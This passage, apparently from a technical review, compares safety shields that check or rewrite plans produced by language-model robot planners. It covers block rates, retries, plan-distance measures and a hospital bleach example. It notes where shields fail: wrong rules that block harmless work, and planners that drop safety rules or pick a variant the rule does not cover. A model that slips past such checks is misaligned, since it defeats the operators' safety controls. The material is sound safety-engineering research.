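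On 100 simulated household tasks, LogicGuard raised the completion rate from 47 to 72 per cent. In the game Minecraft, where the agent had to mine a diamond, the planner SayCan failed in all five runs without LogicGuard and succeeded in all five with it. Another planner, InnerMonologue, improved from four successes to five. Its average number of actions fell from 45.5 to 35.8, and the share of its actions that failed fell from 23 to 4.5 per cent.

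These results show that a fixed planner can benefit from having an action blocked, but they don't measure how much a safety rule reduces task performance. The second model wrote its rules to prevent errors and wasted moves, so obeying them helped with the task. On the household tasks, LogicGuard also revised its rules up to twice for tasks that had failed, and some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. LogicGuard deletes a rule after the planner violates it too many times. That makes sense for a rule about efficiency, but a safety shield that did the same could no longer guarantee safety.

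Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, changed the planner itself. They trained language models first on verified plans and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a program that checks each plan. The four types of problem had rules such as stacking blocks in a stable order and never overloading a ferry. The table shows the average results for a model with 14 billion parameters. In the last two columns, the checking program explained each error and let the model try again:

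| Planner | Correct plans, one attempt | Correct plans, with retries | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0% | 25.0% | 4.13 |
| After training | 95.5% | 97.5% | 1.16 |

Feedback alone could not replace training here. However, most of the untrained model's plans failed because they had the wrong format or contained impossible actions, and comparatively few because they broke a safety rule. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to plan in an unfamiliar notation.

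Xu and colleagues separated the two effects in their tests of SLoSa. They trained copies of a smaller model on the same number of plans, then examined only the plans the models produced that reached the goal. Of these, 80 per cent broke a rule when the training plans came from problems without safety rules, compared with 0.8 per cent when the training plans came from problems in which a rule changes the solution. Neither method trains the planner under a filter that replaces its actions, so the no-loss theorem doesn't apply directly. But a shield has little to correct when the planner has been trained on the second kind of problem.

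### How false blocks add up over a plan

Some systems, including RoboGuard, check a complete plan and reject it if any step fails. If a shield wrongly blocks each harmless step with probability 2 per cent, independently of the others, a plan of ten harmless steps passes with probability 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817. The shield therefore rejects about 18 per cent of such plans. With 30 steps, it rejects about 45 per cent.

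Checking each step separately doesn't change these figures if the robot gives up at the first block. Replacing the blocked step helps. If the planner finds an acceptable alternative for 90 per cent of the wrongly blocked steps, the probability that any given step ends the task falls to 0.02 · 0.1 = 0.002. Over ten steps, the shield stops about 2 per cent of harmless tasks instead of 18 per cent.

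A shield that checks steps during execution may block the seventh step after the robot has completed six. If one of the six was cutting a cable to length, a new plan may come too late because the cut can't be undone. The designer can avoid this by checking the whole plan in advance and replacing only the blocked steps, as long as the plan doesn't depend on what the robot finds along the way.

A planner can also write a completely new plan after a rejection. How much this helps depends on whether the errors recur. The table compares independent errors with a case in which 9 per cent of tasks meet the same false block on every attempt, for instance because of a wrong formula or a mislabelled object:

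| Attempts allowed | Harmless tasks rejected, independent errors | Harmless tasks rejected, some errors recurring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 9.1% |

With recurring errors, no number of retries brings the rate below 9 per cent.

Real planners repeat their mistakes in much the same way. After the first stage of SLoSa's training, one model solved 62 per cent of the problems on its first attempt. Xu and colleagues found that two retries raised this to only 68 per cent, even though the model received an explanation of each error. Independent attempts would have raised it to about 95 per cent. After the second stage, two retries raised the rate from 74 to 77.5 per cent, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to 98 per cent.

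Earlier feedback can prevent some of this repetition. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks plans while a model is still reasoning. When the model writes a word such as "wait", a program makes it list its plan so far and has a verifier check it. The program sends the model an explanation of any error, ends the reasoning as soon as a plan is valid, and prompts the model for a new strategy if the same error appears three times in a row. Stopping early matters because models sometimes abandon a correct plan. On one set of problems, 84 per cent of one model's failures came after it had found a valid plan.

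| Method | Valid plans, 14-billion-parameter model | Valid plans, 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Feedback on finished plans | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| Feedback during reasoning | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Both | 90.8% | 98.4% |

Most of the errors in these tests were impossible actions, and the verifier had an exact description of each problem. If the verifier's formula is wrong, a planner that gets feedback during reasoning only receives the same incorrect objection earlier.

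The robot needs information from a different source to escape a recurring false block. HERACLEs uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to turn the language model's scores into a set of next actions that contains a correct one with a chosen probability. If the set holds more than one action, the robot first asks for a different sub-task, such as delivering the apple instead of the drink. If no other sub-task is available, it asks a person. Wang and colleagues designed this for uncertainty about the plan, but a designer could also have the robot ask a person after repeated blocks, since a person can notice that a rule is wrong.

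### Which safe plan is closest

A shield that changes a plan as little as possible needs a measure of how close two plans are. The simplest is edit distance, the number of steps the shield inserts, deletes or replaces, but minimizing it can favour plans that achieve nothing.

Suppose a hospital robot has to take bleach from the storeroom to the laundry. Its plan is to grab the bleach, enter the canteen, enter the laundry and put down the bleach. A rule forbids carrying chemicals through the canteen, and the only other route leads through a corridor, a lift and a yard. Assume that the planner gives each step of the detour a probability of 0.8 and each step of a plan that goes nowhere a probability of 0.6:

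| Safe plan | Edits | Probability of the whole plan | Average per step | Bleach delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the bleach, put it down | 2 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.6 | No |
| Grab the bleach, take the detour, put it down in the laundry | 3 | 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26 | 0.8 | Yes |

Leaving the bleach in the storeroom takes two edits, and no safe plan takes fewer, so a shield that minimises edit distance chooses that plan. Ranking plans by the planner's probability for the whole plan leads to the same choice, because every additional step lowers the product of the step probabilities. Ranking them by the average probability per step (the geometric mean) favours the detour. Choosing one step at a time by probability, as SELP does, also favours the detour if the planner gives entering the corridor a higher probability than putting the bleach down.

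The planner's own ranking is therefore a better guide than edit distance, since it reflects the planner's goal. But to use it, the shield needs the model's probabilities, as does the measure that STARs use. The ranking can also favour a close variant of the blocked action that the rule happens not to cover, such as carrying the bleach through the canteen's kitchen.

A third measure is how much of the user's task the planner still carries out. RuleGraph, the planner in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, splits an instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones and plans for the rest, which is why it did much better on mixed instructions than systems that accept or reject an instruction as a whole. In a separate test, it completed all 40 harmless instructions, although a true refusal rate of up to 7 per cent is consistent with that result.

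Preserving the task in this way has a risk, because a language model decides which parts are legitimate. RuleGraph then drops any safety rule that would make a legitimate part impossible. If the model misjudges a harmful request as legitimate, RuleGraph may drop the rule that should have blocked it.

A designer can avoid this by ranking the aims. The shield keeps only the safe plans, then only those that complete the task, and picks the one with the fewest edits. In the hospital, this selects the detour. If no safe plan completes the task, the shield should stop the robot and report why, because the nearest safe plan would be useless. This method needs a formal description of the task as well as the rules, so the translator must produce one more correct formula.

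### How large a loss to expect

There are good reasons to expect small losses. Everyday tasks often have several solutions, and a language model can switch to another without retraining. Current models also obey many rules in their prompts. In the SLoSa tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 produced 123 executable plans, and only one broke a safety rule, so a correct shield would have had almost nothing to block. This evidence is limited. The two models wrote 400 plans in total, and most of the others contained impossible actions, so the verifier rejected them before checking the safety rules. Both models also had to answer without written reasoning.

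Losses could be larger than this, because all of the above assumes correct rules and labels. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, warns that a planner with a mistranslated specification will optimise for the wrong task. Neither a more permissive algorithm nor retries help with this. If a wrong formula forbids a necessary step in one task out of ten, the robot fails at least 10 per cent of its tasks, whereas ordinary false blocks stopped only 2 per cent in the step-by-step example above.

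The best direct evidence for this concern comes from Yang and colleagues' tests of Safety Chip, in which task success was 10 to 22 percentage points lower when no expert had checked the formulas. Small losses are therefore plausible for a robot with a short list of checked rules and objects that it recognises reliably, but much less likely when a language model writes new rules for every instruction or scene.
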